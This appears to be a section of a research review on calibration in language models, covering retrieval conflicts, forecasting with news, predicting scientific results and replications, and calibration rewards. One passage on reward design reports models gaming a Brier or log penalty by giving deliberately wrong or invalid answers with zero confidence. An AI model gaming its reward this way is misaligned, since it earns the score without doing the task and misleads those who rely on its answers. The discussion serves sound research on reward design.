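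Search results often lack the answer. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call documents sufficient if they contain enough information to answer the question definitively. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label documents as sufficient or not, and it was right on 93% of 115 test cases.

Models abstained less when they had documents. The abstention rate fell from 84% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 34% to 31% for GPT-4o and from 100% to 19% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Part of this fall is desirable, because the documents often supplied the answer. But when the documents were insufficient, the models gave many wrong answers instead of abstaining.

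Leading models correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions for which the documents were insufficient, so abstaining on all of them would be too strict. The models could answer some of these questions without the documents, and for others the documents supplied information the models lacked. Joren and colleagues therefore predicted each model's errors from both its confidence and a label for whether the documents were sufficient. On HotpotQA, this raised accuracy by over 10% among the answers Gemma 27B kept at the strictest settings. The model's confidence alone evidently didn't fully reflect whether the documents contained the answer. On another dataset, adding the label didn't improve the same model's results.

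These models are now old, but checking the documents separately is still sensible. *Reliable Decision Making via Calibration Oriented Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) also adds a trained component to estimate confidence in decisions guided by retrieved text, and reports better accuracy and calibration.

### When memory and document disagree

If a document contradicts what a model remembers, the best answer depends on how reliable each source is. Suppose documents are right 90% of the time, and the model's memory is right about 95% of well-known facts and 40% of obscure ones. If their errors are independent, the chances when the two disagree are:

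| Fact | Memory right | Document right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 66% | 31% | 3% |
| Obscure | 6% | 84% | 9% |

A calibrated model would keep its answer on the well-known fact but lower its confidence from 95% to 66%. On the obscure fact, it would switch to the document's answer with 84% confidence. Liu and colleagues tested models on conflicts between documents, but those models should have become less confident for the same reason.

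Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested whether models follow a document or their own memory. The test used 450 PopQA questions, each paired with a one-sentence document that gave a false answer. In one version, the model saw the document and the question together. In another, it answered from memory first and then saw the document, which the prompt introduced as a new source that disagreed. The table shows how often models gave the false answer.

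| Model | Document from the start: obscure | Document from the start: well known | Answered first: obscure | Answered first: well known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 99% | 95% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 99% | 95% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97% | 94% | 64% | 43% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95% | 72% | 85% | 54% |

When the document came first, most models followed it almost regardless of how well known the subject was. Models relied on memory much more when they had stated their own answer before seeing the document, especially on well-known subjects. The difference was negligible for Gemini, and DeepSeek's low figures partly reflect replies that gave neither the document's answer nor the model's own.

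Instructions had an even larger effect. When told to use only the document, all five models gave the false answer every time. When told to rely on their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini gave the false answer only 6% to 12% of the time, compared with 51% for Llama and 71% for DeepSeek. So the leading models could often recall their own answer, but by default they followed the document.

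Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, found a weaker and less consistent effect of familiarity in 31 open models. They put a false statement about a country's capital before a question about that capital. In 17 models, answers came from memory more often for frequently mentioned countries, but the effect disappeared in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. Rewording the question could change how often a model answered from memory by up to 95 percentage points, so which source a model relies on is hardly a fixed property of the model. Small models can also seem to favor documents when they just don't have the answer in memory. Several couldn't name the author of any of the books in the test, even without a false statement.

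None of these experiments measured confidence, so they can't show whether models become suitably less certain when sources disagree.

### Rare entities and changed facts

On rare entities, following a retrieved document is usually sensible because the model's own answer is often wrong. But the model also has little knowledge to help it catch a bad document. In a test with conflicting evidence in two languages, *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026) found the lowest accuracy when the model knew the answer in neither language. This is partly inevitable because such a model can't fall back on memory, but it shows how much accuracy depends on the quality of the documents. Searches for rare entities can also return pages about a better-known namesake, or nothing at all. Empty results can mislead too. For example, citation checkers have flagged real papers because a database had no record of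 them.

When a well-known fact has changed, a model should give more weight to a retrieved document than to its memory, unlike with other well-known facts. The model may have learned the old answer very well, so confidence based on familiarity would lead it to reject a correct new document. Jeripity Venkata cites an earlier study, *DynamicQA*, which found that a fact's changeability predicted resistance to documents better than its popularity did. The 450 PopQA questions mostly concern stable facts, such as who directed a film, so the results above may not apply to facts that change, such as who holds an office.

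Documents also go out of date. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of Argentina's football team, who were world champions from 2022 until they lost the 2026 final to Spain. A 2024 article that calls them the champions was right when it appeared. The earlier calculation for a post that changes hands every two years on average also applies to documents, if time is counted from the article's date instead of the training cutoff. The name of the holder in a three-month-old article has an 88% chance of still being right, compared with 37% in a two-year-old article. Retrieval therefore helps calibration on changed facts only if the model accounts for the documents' dates.

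Liu and colleagues propose that when retrieved passages contradict one another, a model should ignore them and answer from memory. This would be risky for post-cutoff questions. If one passage names the old president and another the new one, a model answering from memory will favour the old one. Comparing the passages' dates would resolve the conflict better.

Joren and colleagues included questions from FreshQA, which covers changing facts. Most of these questions came with enough information to answer them, because FreshQA's makers had chosen up-to-date pages that support the answers. This tests whether a model can use the right page, but not whether a search would find that page among older ones.

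### Adding news to forecasts

No document contains the answer to an unresolved question, so a model has to judge how far each piece of news should move its forecast. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) asked four models 150 questions about events between January and July 2025, first without news and then with up to ten snippets published before each question opened. The next table shows the models' average accuracy.

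| Topic (25 questions each) | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |
| All | 64% | 62% |

News made almost no difference overall. With 25 questions per topic, a 12-point change is only three questions, so even the larger differences could be due to chance. The paper's Brier scores and ECE are unreliable because, as on KalshiBench, some models seem to have stated their confidence in their chosen answer instead of the probability of Yes. GPT-4.1, for example, got 88% of the geopolitics questions right without news but had an ECE of 0.45.

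The examples are more useful than the averages. Karkar and Chopra describe three ways in which news led models astray:

- **Recency bias.** A model gave a 34% chance that the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on 13 June. After reading that it was near a record, the model raised this to 54%, and the index fell short.
- **Overweighting rumours.** A model was 85% confident that US tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June. After reading that they were likely to rise, it switched to Yes with 65% confidence, and was wrong.
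- **Definition drift.** A model correctly expected applications for MATS, an academic programme, to open in March. After reading news about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, it changed its answer to No.

The third example is a clear mistake, and a particular risk with obscure names. The first is weaker evidence, because 54% may have been a reasonable forecast for an index close to the threshold. Karkar and Chopra don't say how often each problem occurred, or how often news corrected a wrong forecast.

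A larger test found that search usually helps. Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, had ten models forecast 150 Kalshi markets at five points in each market's life, with and without search. They measured skill relative to the market price:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{B_{\text{model}}}{B_{\text{market}}}$$

In Lee and colleagues' tests, search improved every model's overall skill, but it made forecasts worse in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and time. It helped all ten models on macroeconomics and sports, but made seven worse on politics and six worse on science and technology. GPT-5.2's Brier score on politics was about equal to the market's without search and 48% higher (worse) with it. Lee and colleagues give no margins of error, and each topic had only 30 markets.

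The improvement was largest just before markets closed. Recent news matters most then, but the market's Brier score is also low, which makes a given improvement look larger on this scale. Later information that got through the search engine's date filter may also have contributed. Search improved probabilities on average, but the study doesn't report ECE, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better calibration.

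### Whether forecasts move far enough

Calibrated forecasters should change their probabilities in proportion to the evidence. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2026) introduced a test of this called *EvolveCast*. Each model forecasts before and after seeing a news item, and the test compares the change in its forecast with the change in the human crowd's forecast on Metaculus. The test has 1,613 pairs of a question and a news item, drawn from 203 questions.

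The models' stated forecasts moved in the same direction as the crowd's, or stayed the same when the crowd's did, in 22% to 35% of cases. Choosing at random between up, down and no change would match the crowd 33% of the time. The size of the change typically differed from the crowd's by about 15 percentage points. The models' forecasts were also further from the crowd's after the news than before, as expected if the crowd moved and the models mostly didn't. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models update too cautiously.

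Asking models directly whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all worked better than asking for probabilities. The best model then agreed with the crowd 49% of the time, up from 34%. Its probabilities therefore reflected only part of what it could infer from the news. The two larger reasoning models agreed with the crowd less often when given all the news so far instead of only the latest item.

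Part of the apparent caution may come from the test. Models had to choose a whole number from 1 to 10, so they couldn't express a change of a few percentage points. The crowd may also have reacted to something other than the news item in the test. The test also measured agreement with the crowd rather than calibration. The models had only 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about current leading systems.

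The models in Karkar and Chopra's examples updated too much, while these models updated too little or in the wrong direction. The same model can make both errors if it responds to how prominent a piece of news is instead of how much the news changes the odds.

### Comparing search providers

In its spring 2026 FutureEval tournament, Metaculus ran eleven bots that all used DeepSeek-R1 and differed only in their search setup, including one that did no research. Each bot's score is relative to the other bots, and 3 points mean roughly 3% more probability on the actual outcome.

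Perplexity's Sonar Pro had the highest average score, 3.47 (95% interval −2.04 to 8.99), followed by AskNews with 3.23 (−0.29 to 6.76). AskNews scored higher than the bot without research, but their intervals overlapped, so search may have added several points or nothing. Only three setups, two from Exa and one using Gemini 2.5 Pro, had intervals entirely below that of AskNews.

Overlapping intervals don't show that two setups are equally good. The bots answered the same questions, so comparing them question by question would be more sensitive. The scores also measure accuracy, not calibration. DeepSeek-R1 may have used the research less well than newer models would. Search did improve Claude Opus 5.5's Brier score in the backtest by Wang and colleagues.

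### Whether a document makes a question familiar

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do equally well on real and invented subjects when the document contains everything they need, as they would if retrieval fully made up for missing knowledge. They used 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous topics, with 1,200 questions about them, and made ten versions of each text with invented names, dates and numbers but the same structure and reasoning.

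All nine models did significantly worse on the invented versions of the texts when a question required reasoning and its answer depended on the replaced details. GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy fell by 7 percentage points on these questions, and by the same amount on questions whose answer appeared word for word in the text. The models rarely gave the real fact in place of the invented one, so they weren't simply answering from memory. Memory may still have helped them follow the original texts, and the invented names may have been harder to process.

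A document therefore makes an unfamiliar question easier, but not as easy as a familiar one. Even with a complete and correct document, a calibrated model should be somewhat less confident about an unfamiliar subject. Tighidet and colleagues didn't test whether models are. With ordinary search results, the larger problem is judging whether the documents are relevant, current and right. Evidence from small and older models suggests that they do this poorly and that their confidence barely reflects it. There is good evidence that search makes current leading models more accurate, but much less evidence on whether their confidence falls when the search goes wrong.

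## Predicting unpublished scientific results and replications

Predicting the results of unpublished experiments is a strong test of a model because the answers were never in its training data and no search can find them. An experiment provides each answer later. There is usually no market price to copy, and testers can ask hundreds of questions at once without waiting for events.

Most studies use results published after the model's training cutoff. This is an imperfect test because researchers may have described those results in preprints or conference talks before the cutoff. Published results are also a biased sample, since journals mostly print experiments that worked. If 90% of published experiments support their hypothesis, a model that always predicts success will be right 90% of the time without using any information about the individual experiments.

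### Telling a real abstract from an altered one

The best-known test is BrainBench, from *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024). Each item pairs an abstract published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023 with an altered version that keeps the background and methods but changes the result, for example from "decreases" to "increases". Neuroscientists wrote 200 of the altered versions, and GPT-4 wrote another 100.

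Luo and colleagues computed each model's perplexity on each version and counted the version with the lower perplexity, meaning the less surprising one, as the model's choice. On the 200 items written by people, 15 models from 2022 and 2023 were right 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% for 171 human experts. Counting only answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on an item raised human accuracy to 66.2%.

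Three checks address the possibility that the models had memorized the abstracts:

- **Compression.** Text that an ordinary compression program finds hard to shorten, but that a model finds unsurprising, has probably been memorized. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern and BrainBench did not.
- **Publication month.** Models did no better on papers from early 2023, which were likelier to have appeared as preprints before training ended.
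- **Training from scratch.** Luo and colleagues trained small models on neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022, leaving out preprints and the BrainBench items. The smallest, with 124 million parameters, scored 63%, and one with 774 million scored 72%.

The first check is weak, because articles known to be in a model's training data mostly looked the same on this measure as articles known to be absent. The check can detect a text that appears many times in the training data, but probably not one that appears once. The third check is much stronger. A small model with no access to the test papers still beat the experts, so memorization can't explain the whole result.

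The models could still have picked the real abstract without predicting the experiment. Scientists write the background section after they know the result, so an abstract that opens with a brain region's role in fear will probably report that the region mattered. An altered result may also fit the rest of the abstract less well. Luo and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply when the models saw only the sentences containing the result, and also fell when sentences from other abstracts in the same subfield replaced some of the context. This shows that the models used the rest of the abstract, but they could have used it either to predict the result or to notice a mismatch.

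*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on text written backwards also do well on BrainBench, and concludes that language models are general pattern learners. Success on the test therefore doesn't require reading an abstract as a scientist would, though it may require learning which findings tend to go with which methods, since reversed text contains the same associations.

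### Why a gap in perplexity is not a probability

Luo and colleagues describe both the models and the experts as calibrated. They ranked each model's answers by the size of the gap in perplexity, divided them into 20 groups and found that accuracy rose with the gap. This report calls this discrimination between right and wrong answers. A ranking doesn't assign probabilities, so it can't show whether an answer in the top group deserves 85% confidence or 99%. The experts marked their confidence on a slider from "lower" to "higher", which doesn't give a probability either.

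There is a direct way to turn the gap into a probability. If the two versions have the same length of $T$ tokens and are equally likely beforehand, then

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+\left(\text{PPL}_A/\text{PPL}_B\right)^{T}},$$

where PPL is perplexity. For abstracts of 250 tokens with perplexities of 8.0 and 8.2, this gives version A a probability of 99.8%. The formula treats every small difference in wording as evidence about the result and multiplies it all together, so it will easily produce extreme confidence. A tester could instead fit a curve from the gap to the observed accuracy, as Luo and colleagues did with logistic regression, but would then have to check the curve on new items.

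Even a calibrated probability would only be the chance that A is the published version, given that exactly one of the two is. Suppose a model correctly gives "increases" a 90% probability over "decreases", but there is a 60% chance that the experiment would find no clear effect. The probability of finding an increase is then 0.9 × 0.4, or 36%. The published finding may also be wrong, as about half of published findings in the social and behavioural sciences fail to replicate.

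### Effects in survey experiments

In survey experiments, researchers show people different versions of a message and compare their answers. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to answer as a representative sample of Americans would after seeing each version. They used the difference between the average simulated answers as the predicted effect. Across 476 effects from 70 preregistered experiments, the predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects and were at least as good as human forecasts.

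The 2026 published version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects from 70 experiments with 119,330 participants. It reports that the correlation stayed high for studies not published or posted by GPT-4's training cutoff. This is the most important result for unfamiliar questions, because those effects can't have been in the training data. Similar earlier experiments may well have been, but using those is legitimate prediction. In a second archive of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, correlations were lower, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

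The predicted effects were systematically too large. Correlation does not measure this kind of error. If the true effects of three messages are 1, 2 and 4 percentage points and a model predicts 3, 6 and 12, the correlation is perfect even though every prediction is three times the true effect. The number of participants a study needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a researcher who planned a study using the predictions in this example would recruit a ninth of the people required.

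Dividing the predictions by three would fix this example, but each prediction would still be a single number with no measure of uncertainty. A calibration test would need ranges, such as 80% intervals, which should contain the true effect 80% of the time.

Other studies suggest that models predict simple effects better than complicated ones. *The AI interviewer* reports that Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate 154 psychology experiments and reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, report 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments from the economics literature, with lower accuracy on those involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. These experiments came from existing papers, so some of the results may have been in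 the models' training data.

It is less clear how well such predictions carry over to new kinds of experiment. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on individual answers from 210 past experiments, which improved predictions even for studies not used in training. In *Snake Oil or Panacea?*, Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026) found that predictors of behaviour built on language models often relied on accidental patterns. Under new experimental conditions, these predictors could be wildly wrong or even reverse the true relationship, and standard validation did not detect this. Both findings can hold if new studies from the same archive usually resemble those used for training.

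### Which AI research ideas work

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a language-model system could predict which of two research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. Both ideas in a pair came from the same paper, and at least one was published after 1 June 2024, the training cutoff of GPT-4.1. People checked all 1,585 test pairs. The system searched for earlier papers and summarized them.

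| Predictor | Pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with search | 1,585 | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 with search, trained on 6,000 earlier pairs | 1,585 | 77% |
| The trained system, language-processing topics | 45 | 64.4% |
| Majority of five human experts, same topics | 45 | 48.9% |
| The trained system, unpublished ideas | 33 | 63.6% |

Wen and colleagues conclude that models without special training do no better than guessing, but their scoring rule makes this less certain. They asked about each pair twice, with the order reversed, and counted the model as wrong if its two answers disagreed. A model that guessed at random each time would score only 25%, so a score of 52% could reflect some knowledge combined with a strong preference for the first or second position.

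The comparison with experts is also less decisive than the percentages make it seem. On 45 pairs, the system got 29 right and the expert majority got 22. Choosing the best expert on each topic after the fact raises the experts' score to 27.

Leakage is hardest to rule out for the published ideas. Papers often circulate as preprints before publication, and each new idea's description came from the paper that reported how well it worked. Wen and colleagues told the model that wrote the descriptions to leave out results, but the descriptions could still have reflected some of the authors' enthusiasm. Authors also tend to publish when their own method wins, so always choosing the newer idea might work well. The system's accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea had won, which is good evidence that it didn't rely on this shortcut.

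A language model also generated hundreds of other features the system might rely on, such as complexity or specialization. For the 289 that could be tested, accuracy averaged 81.3% when the feature pointed to the winning idea and 68.5% when it did not. The system therefore seems to rely partly on these features or on something associated with them. Adding the name of a famous laboratory to the losing idea made little difference.

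The 33 unpublished pairs are the part of the study least exposed to leakage, because their results had never appeared on the internet. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each idea. The system got 21 pairs right (64%), and random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. The drop from 77% in the main result doesn't prove that leakage inflated that result, since the unpublished ideas were all about prompting and accuracy was similarly low on the 45 published language-processing pairs.

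*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that small models trained for the task matched or beat leading general ones. Its data came from public leaderboards on language processing, so it has the same problem with selective publication. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used over 2,600 experimental records from nine research settings. Giving a model lessons from past experiments in the same setting raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual results by 0.27. Across 13 models, these lessons could help more than switching models or allowing more reasoning.

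A model's knowledge of closely related experiments may therefore matter more than its general ability. But these results concern choosing and ranking ideas, not calibration.

### Human forecasts of replications

Replications avoid the problem that published findings are mostly positive. In a replication, researchers repeat a study with new participants or data, and the usual standard for success is a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports results from SCORE, a US-funded programme on the credibility of social and behavioural research. Researchers tried to replicate 164 papers and succeeded with 49% of them, and the effects averaged less than half their original size. A forecaster therefore can't score well by always predicting success.

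SCORE collected human forecasts in two ways. In Replication Markets, people answered surveys and traded contracts on the outcomes. In the repliCATS project, small groups discussed each claim before giving estimates. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, by Mody and colleagues, compares both sets of forecasts with the results of 37 replications. Each had a median AUROC of 0.76. The market forecasts classified 73% of the outcomes correctly and the group forecasts 68%, though these figures depend on how the researchers combined the forecasts. The more widely quoted 76% and 78% are the best results from several ways of combining them. With 37 replications, the margin of error on such a percentage is about 15 points either way.

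Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, that markets could predict to some extent whether classic psychology findings would replicate. They stress that the predictions were far from perfect and that running a replication is much more informative.

### How much the reported statistics reveal

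A model that reads a paper can see its sample size and p-values, and these alone predict replication about as well as experts do. Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, show this with a forecast based only on the original p-value and the range of effects typical of the field. If the true effect is $z$ standard errors above zero, a replication of the same size succeeds with probability

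$$1-\Phi(1.96-z),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An original p-value of 0.05 means that the estimate was 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were equally large, the chance of success would be 50%. But estimates that only just reach significance have usually had some luck, so the true effect tends to be smaller. Averaging over the effects that could lie behind such a p-value gives a chance of 25% in experimental economics, 22% in psychology and 10% in experimental social science.

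Vu and Faridani compared this method with prediction markets on 70 replications, adjusting for the replicators' larger samples.

| Field | Brier score, prediction markets | Brier score, p-value method |
|---|---|---|
| Social science | 0.190 | 0.217 |
| Economics | 0.226 | 0.188 |
| Psychology | 0.243 | 0.243 |
| All, fields weighted equally | 0.220 | 0.216 |

The overall difference is far too small to show that either method is better. In psychology, neither did much better than always forecasting 50%, which scores 0.25. On a plot of outcomes against forecasts, the p-value method's line lay almost exactly on the diagonal, while the markets' line lay below it because traders were too optimistic. A test of perfect calibration gave a p-value of 0.76 for the p-value method and 0.08 for the markets. With only 70 studies, such a test would miss moderate miscalibration.

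A language model that predicts replications with a Brier score of 0.22 may therefore be relying only on the reported statistics. It could also be responding to writing style. *The Language of Non Replicable Research* examines how much wording helps predict the outcomes of 299 replicated studies, controlling for much other information about the articles. Tests of language models need the same kind of control, and the p-value method is an easy one to add.

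### Automated forecasts of replications

SCORE's own automated systems did poorly at predicting replication. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, tested three, including one in which software agents traded in an artificial market. The systems learned to predict human experts' judgements of claims. Their scores matched the spread of human judgements modestly well, which Rajtmajer and colleagues call calibration, but did not distinguish claims that replicated from claims that did not.

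A more direct use of language models is to simulate a study's participants and see whether the effect appears. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (Saynova, Hansson and colleagues, 2025) did this for 14 studies, nine of which had replicated. The best F1 score was 77%, from the small model Mistral 7B. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are right with the share of true cases that are found. If the score refers to finding the replicable studies, calling all 14 replicable would have scored 78%. The paper also found that simulated answers with too little variation biased the estimated effects, which may be relevant to the exaggerated effects in GPT-4's survey predictions.

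The largest public test is a competition that the Center for Open Science ran in three rounds from 2025. Teams could use any automated method to give each claim a probability of replicating, so the results aren't specific to language models. The next table combines figures from the center's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* and *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*. The last column compares the claims with scores in the top fifth to those with scores in the bottom fifth.

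| Round | Claims | Replicated | Teams with a Brier score below 0.25 | Gap in replication rate, top and bottom fifths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 52% | 0 of 10 | 4 points |
| 2 | 130 | 55% | 15 of 15 | 45 points |
| 3 | 41 | 46% | 8 of 15 | 32 points |

In the first round, about half the claims replicated regardless of the probability the teams had given them. In the second round, after teams had received these outcomes to train on, the replication rate rose steadily with the forecast probability. Extreme forecasts were still too confident. Claims rated below 30% replicated more often than predicted, and those rated above 90% replicated less often.

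Calibration got worse again in the third round, especially among the highest forecasts. The claims came from a separate project on health behaviour, and fewer of them replicated. The Center for Open Science suggests that teams had become used to the earlier rate. Expecting that rate to continue could by itself push a forecaster's score above 0.25, which is worse than giving 50% to every claim. Someone who gave 55% to every claim would have scored 0.2475 in the second round and 0.2565 in the third. The small number of claims also adds a lot of noise, since a fifth of 41 is only about eight.

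All these figures use each team's best set of predictions, which could be identified only once the outcomes were known, so they somewhat overstate the methods' accuracy. The organisers regard a Brier score of 0.25 as a low bar and want systems to score below 0.20 consistently before anyone relies on them to assess research.

No one seems to have published a reliability diagram for a current leading language model on replications whose outcomes were still secret. It is getting harder to make one with SCORE's claims, because the programme has made its data public and newer models may train on the answers.

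## Training for calibration and testing whether it carries over

Teams in the replicability competition forecast much better once they had past outcomes to learn from, but their calibration got worse when the claims came from a different project. Any training for calibration could fail in the same way. Researchers can test for this by training a model's calibration on one kind of question and measuring it on another.

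A model's calibration can improve on the new questions without the model learning much about its own uncertainty. Suppose it gives 95% confidence to every answer and gets 40% of them right. If training teaches it to give 40% every time, its ECE falls from 0.55 to zero, but its AUROC stays at 0.5. On an easier set where it gets 90% right, the same training would raise its ECE from 0.05 to 0.50.

AUROC on the new questions helps show whether a model gives lower confidence to the answers that are more likely to be wrong, or has only become less confident on average. A tester also has to check whether average confidence follows accuracy from one question set to another, because a model could rank its answers well within every set and still be as confident on hard sets as on easy ones.

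### Early experiments

Kadavath and colleagues trained language models to predict P(IK), the chance that they would answer a question correctly. For each question, they sampled 30 answers and used the share that were right as the training target. They trained one version only on TriviaQA, which contains trivia questions, and another on trivia, arithmetic, Python functions and LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. They did not train either version on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems.

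| Test | AUROC: trivia only | AUROC: four tasks | Brier score: trivia only | Brier score: four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The version trained on trivia could tell easy sums from hard ones, but the probabilities it gave them were far off. On LAMBADA it gave low probabilities to everything and scored worse than it would have by always answering 50%. Broader training helped even on GSM8K, though there it changed the model from mostly underconfident to overconfident.

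In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems. The target confidence was GPT-3's accuracy on each type of problem. They then tested it on multiplication and division, and on questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime below 208. They compared the results with a baseline that always gave the average training accuracy as its confidence.

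On the questions with several answers, stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220, against 0.341 for the constant. Much of that difference arose because GPT-3 answered more of these questions correctly, which left the constant 31 points too low. A constant equal to GPT-3's accuracy on these questions would have scored about 0.244. But the stated confidences were off by 16 points on average, so to score 0.220 GPT-3 must have given higher confidence on easier questions than on harder ones. On multiplication and division, stated confidence did no better than the constant (0.155 against 0.153), and GPT-3's token probabilities scored 0.104 without any training.

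### How a calibration reward works

Later experiments mostly use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a score and becomes likelier to repeat what scored well. With a yes/no forecast, each round of training has four steps:

1. **Forecast.** The model reads a question and writes several separate lines of reasoning, each ending in a probability.
2. **Outcome.** The trainer looks up whether the event happened.
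3. **Score.** A proper scoring rule, such as the Brier or log score, grades each probability.
4. **Update.** The trainer compares each score with the average for that question, then makes the reasoning behind above-average forecasts more likely and the rest less likely.

Suppose the model gives four forecasts for the same event. Each forecast's reward is the negative of its Brier score. The table shows each reward minus the average of the four.

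| Forecast | If the event happens | If it does not | Average if such events happen 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.34 | +0.26 | +0.02 |
| 40% | −0.06 | +0.14 | +0.06 |
| 60% | +0.14 | −0.06 | +0.02 |
| 80% | +0.26 | −0.34 | −0.10 |

On any single question, the best-scoring forecast is always 0% or 100%, depending on the outcome. Over many similar questions where the event happens 40% of the time, a forecast of 40% gets the best average Brier score. The same forecast also gets the best average log score, but the log score penalises confident mistakes much more. If an event happens, lowering the forecast from 1% to 0.1% hardly changes the Brier score but raises the log penalty from 4.6 to 6.9.

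For questions that the model answers itself, the reward also has to encourage right answers. A reward for accuracy alone does nothing about confidence. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.60 on average whether the model calls it 60% or 100% certain. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose subtracting a Brier penalty:

$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

Here $q$ is the stated confidence and $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The same answer, with a 60% chance of being right, now earns 0.36 on average if the model states 60% confidence, but only 0.20 if it states 100%. A model that states its true chance $p$ of being right earns $p^2$ on average, so it also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right.

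The Brier penalty doesn't work alone, because a model can get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, its accuracy fell to zero. Combining accuracy with a log penalty can fail in the same way. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, then earns −0.19 on average, while nonsense given with 0% confidence earns zero. A model trained with this reward on a small guessing game gave an invalid answer nearly every time, though this didn't happen in training on ordinary questions. Yes/no forecasts avoid the problem because the model can't choose which event it is scored on.

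### RLCR inside and outside its training domain

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each with eight paragraphs. In two thirds of the questions, one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer were missing, so the model could learn to notice gaps in the evidence. They then tested it on six other datasets without further training. The last column shows the score from giving every question the same confidence, equal to the model's accuracy.

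| Test | Accuracy | ECE, accuracy-only training | ECE, RLCR | AUROC, RLCR | Brier score, RLCR | Brier score, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (training domain) | 62% | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| TriviaQA | 61% | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12% | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| GPQA (hard science) | 42% | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
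| MATH-500 | 45% | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| GSM8K | 86% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

Averaged over the six new datasets, ECE was 0.46 after accuracy-only training and 0.21 after RLCR, while AUROC was 0.50 and 0.68, respectively. The higher AUROC shows that the model learned more than to lower its confidence. RLCR transferred most clearly to TriviaQA, which has no accompanying text. But TriviaQA was also the only new dataset on which RLCR clearly beat assigning every answer the same confidence, equal to the model's accuracy on that dataset. This comparison is demanding because nobody knows that accuracy in advance, but it shows how far the model's average confidence was from its accuracy.

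On GPQA, the improvement in calibration came almost entirely from lower average confidence. ECE fell by 0.44, but the model's confidence barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones.

The model's confidence also changed little with difficulty. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so average confidence was at most 46% on SimpleQA and at least 61% on CommonsenseQA. The true averages were probably close to those limits, which would mean that confidence differed by about 15 points between the two datasets, while accuracy differed by 79.

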